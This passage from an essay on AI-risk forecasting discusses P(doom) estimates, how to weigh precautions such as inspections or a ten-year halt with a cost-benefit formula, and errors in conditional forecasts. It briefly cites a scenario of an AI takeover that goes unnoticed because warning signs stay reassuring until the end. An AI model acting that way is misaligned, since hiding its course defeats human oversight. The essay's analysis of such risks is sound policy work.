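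It is less clear how much the lower rungs show about the highest. For terrorist attacks, researchers can plot how often attacks of different sizes happen and extend the line to larger ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that this wouldn't work for AI because there have been too few deaths to draw a reliable line, and any line would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people fear. Some takeovers might also happen without reaching any rung. In Greenblatt's story of a takeover that nobody notices, the lower rungs would look reassuring until the end. If everyone survived, even the highest rung wouldn't be reached, because it counts deaths.

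AI models also have weaknesses as forecasters. They now match the best humans on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but their skill on long-range questions remains unproven. Like human forecasters, they have underestimated AI progress. The essay lists one such failure from the summer of 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics.

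The institute's staff doubted that better instructions would solve this. A model told to assume that AI will advance quickly gives higher answers to every question about AI without really working out what would follow. AIRO's models also draw on much the same websites, probably including published estimates of AI risk, so their agreement is only slightly more informative than that of the 241 models in Kauk's experiment. AIRO will be most useful if the institute compares its forecasts on the lower rungs with what happens and corrects the models when they are wrong.

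### When a wide range settles a decision

Harford asks what P(doom) estimates are for. He writes that people make predictions to pass the time, attract attention or build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. An astrologer at the court of Louis XI, for example, used a prediction to protect himself. He had correctly predicted a lady's death, which made the king suspicious enough to plan his execution. When Louis asked the astrologer to predict his own death, he said that he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to keep him alive whether or not the prediction was accurate.

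Harford suspects that exchanging P(doom) figures may be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI. Even an accurate forecast can overlook the question that matters. He gives the example of a mainframe computer maker that carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know the exact probability of a takeover and never ask which precautions would work.

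A simple calculation shows what else it would need to know. A precaution is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of a takeover without the precaution, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, *L* is the loss from a takeover and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Let the loss be 1,000 units. The table compares two measures using invented costs and effects, for a person who puts the risk at 2 percent and another who puts it at 40.

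| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 2% | Benefit at 40% | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspections of AI companies | 0.1 | 10% | 2 | 40 | 0.1% |
| A ten-year halt to AI development | 50 | 50% | 10 | 200 | 10% |

The two people should agree on inspections even though one puts the risk at 2 percent and the other at 40, because 2 percent is already 20 times the risk needed to justify inspections. They should disagree about the halt, because it costs five times its benefit if the risk is 2 percent but only a quarter of its benefit if the risk is 40 percent.

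One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. With these figures, that is true of inspections, but a halt would be worthwhile at 17 percent and not at 2. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. Given the same figures, she would have to support a ten-year halt.

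The case for a halt depends on the other numbers as much as on the risk. If 1,000 units stand for the lives of everyone on Earth, the 50 units of harm from a halt stand for about 400 million lives. A halt would do that much harm only if it delayed medical advances that could save some 40 million people a year. If the harm were a tenth as large, the threshold would fall to 1 percent, and both people should support the halt. If the harm were still 50 units but the halt removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and both should oppose it. If restrictions increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no estimate of the danger could justify them on these grounds.

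Suppose an official can't decide between estimates of 2 and 40 percent. If she considers them equally likely to be right, she should use their average, 21 percent, which favours the halt. If she gives the lower estimate 90 percent of the weight, the average is 5.8 percent, which doesn't favour it. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strong here, because the decision depends on the weights, and she has no better evidence for those than the forecasters had for their estimates. She can ignore this problem when deciding on inspections, because any weights lead to the same answer.

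They also warn against making the loss so large that the probability no longer matters. Some people value all the lives that might ever exist, which can make the loss from extinction practically infinite. The threshold then falls to zero, and any precaution seems worthwhile no matter how unlikely the disaster. But a halt could also lead to disaster, for instance by leaving humanity without a technology it needs to stop a pandemic. With an infinite loss on both sides, the calculation can't show which choice is better.

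Even if the loss is treated as finite, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a risk of just 1 percent would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, because billions of lives are at stake. But in the table, the halt would be worth only 5 units at 1 percent, a tenth of the loss it would cause. The calculation can count against drastic measures as well as for them, but only if the person doing it takes seriously the harm they would do.

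### Forecasts that assume somebody will act

The *p* in this calculation is the risk without the precaution, whereas many published forecasts already allow for precautions that the forecaster expects.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers explained the difference with an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, and someone sure they would succeed could truthfully put the chance of an impact at zero. It would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that forecast, which was zero only because the forecaster expected the mission to go ahead.

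The same mistake is harder to notice with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks the chance of a takeover is 20 percent if governments do nothing and 1 percent if they regulate AI strictly. She is 90 percent sure that they will regulate it. Her overall figure is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percent.

A forecast of 2.9 percent can be correct when it is made and become wrong because someone acts on it. If a minister reads it and concludes that regulation is unnecessary, the risk becomes 20 percent.

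High estimates can lead readers to the opposite mistake of thinking that a treaty would achieve little. A forecaster may put the risk at 40 percent because they think a treaty is unlikely, even if they believe one would reduce the risk.

To fix this, forecasters could estimate the risk without any precautions, but the same reader doubted, much as Christiano had, that such an estimate means anything for AI, because some safety work is part of making a good product. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the risk with and without one particular law, while assuming that the companies' ordinary work stays the same.

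Even then, the wording needs care. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that asking what will happen *if* a policy is adopted isn't the same as asking what the policy will cause. Governments may be more likely to regulate AI when it already looks dangerous. Imagine 100 futures, in half of which AI is dangerous:

| Kind of future | Number | Risk of takeover in each | Expected takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
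| Dangerous AI, regulation | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Dangerous AI, no regulation | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Fairly safe AI, regulation | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Fairly safe AI, no regulation | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |

Regulation halves the risk whether or not AI is dangerous. Yet a takeover happens in 8.1 of the 50 futures with regulation (16 percent) and in only 4.8 of the 50 without it (about 10 percent). A forecaster who correctly reported these two percentages would make regulation look harmful.

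To avoid this, she would have to compare futures in which AI is equally dangerous. A person could do this for one or two factors, but ten factors with two possibilities each would require 1,024 separate forecasts. AI models could produce that many. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, then compare the decision's effects in the game with the models' predictions.
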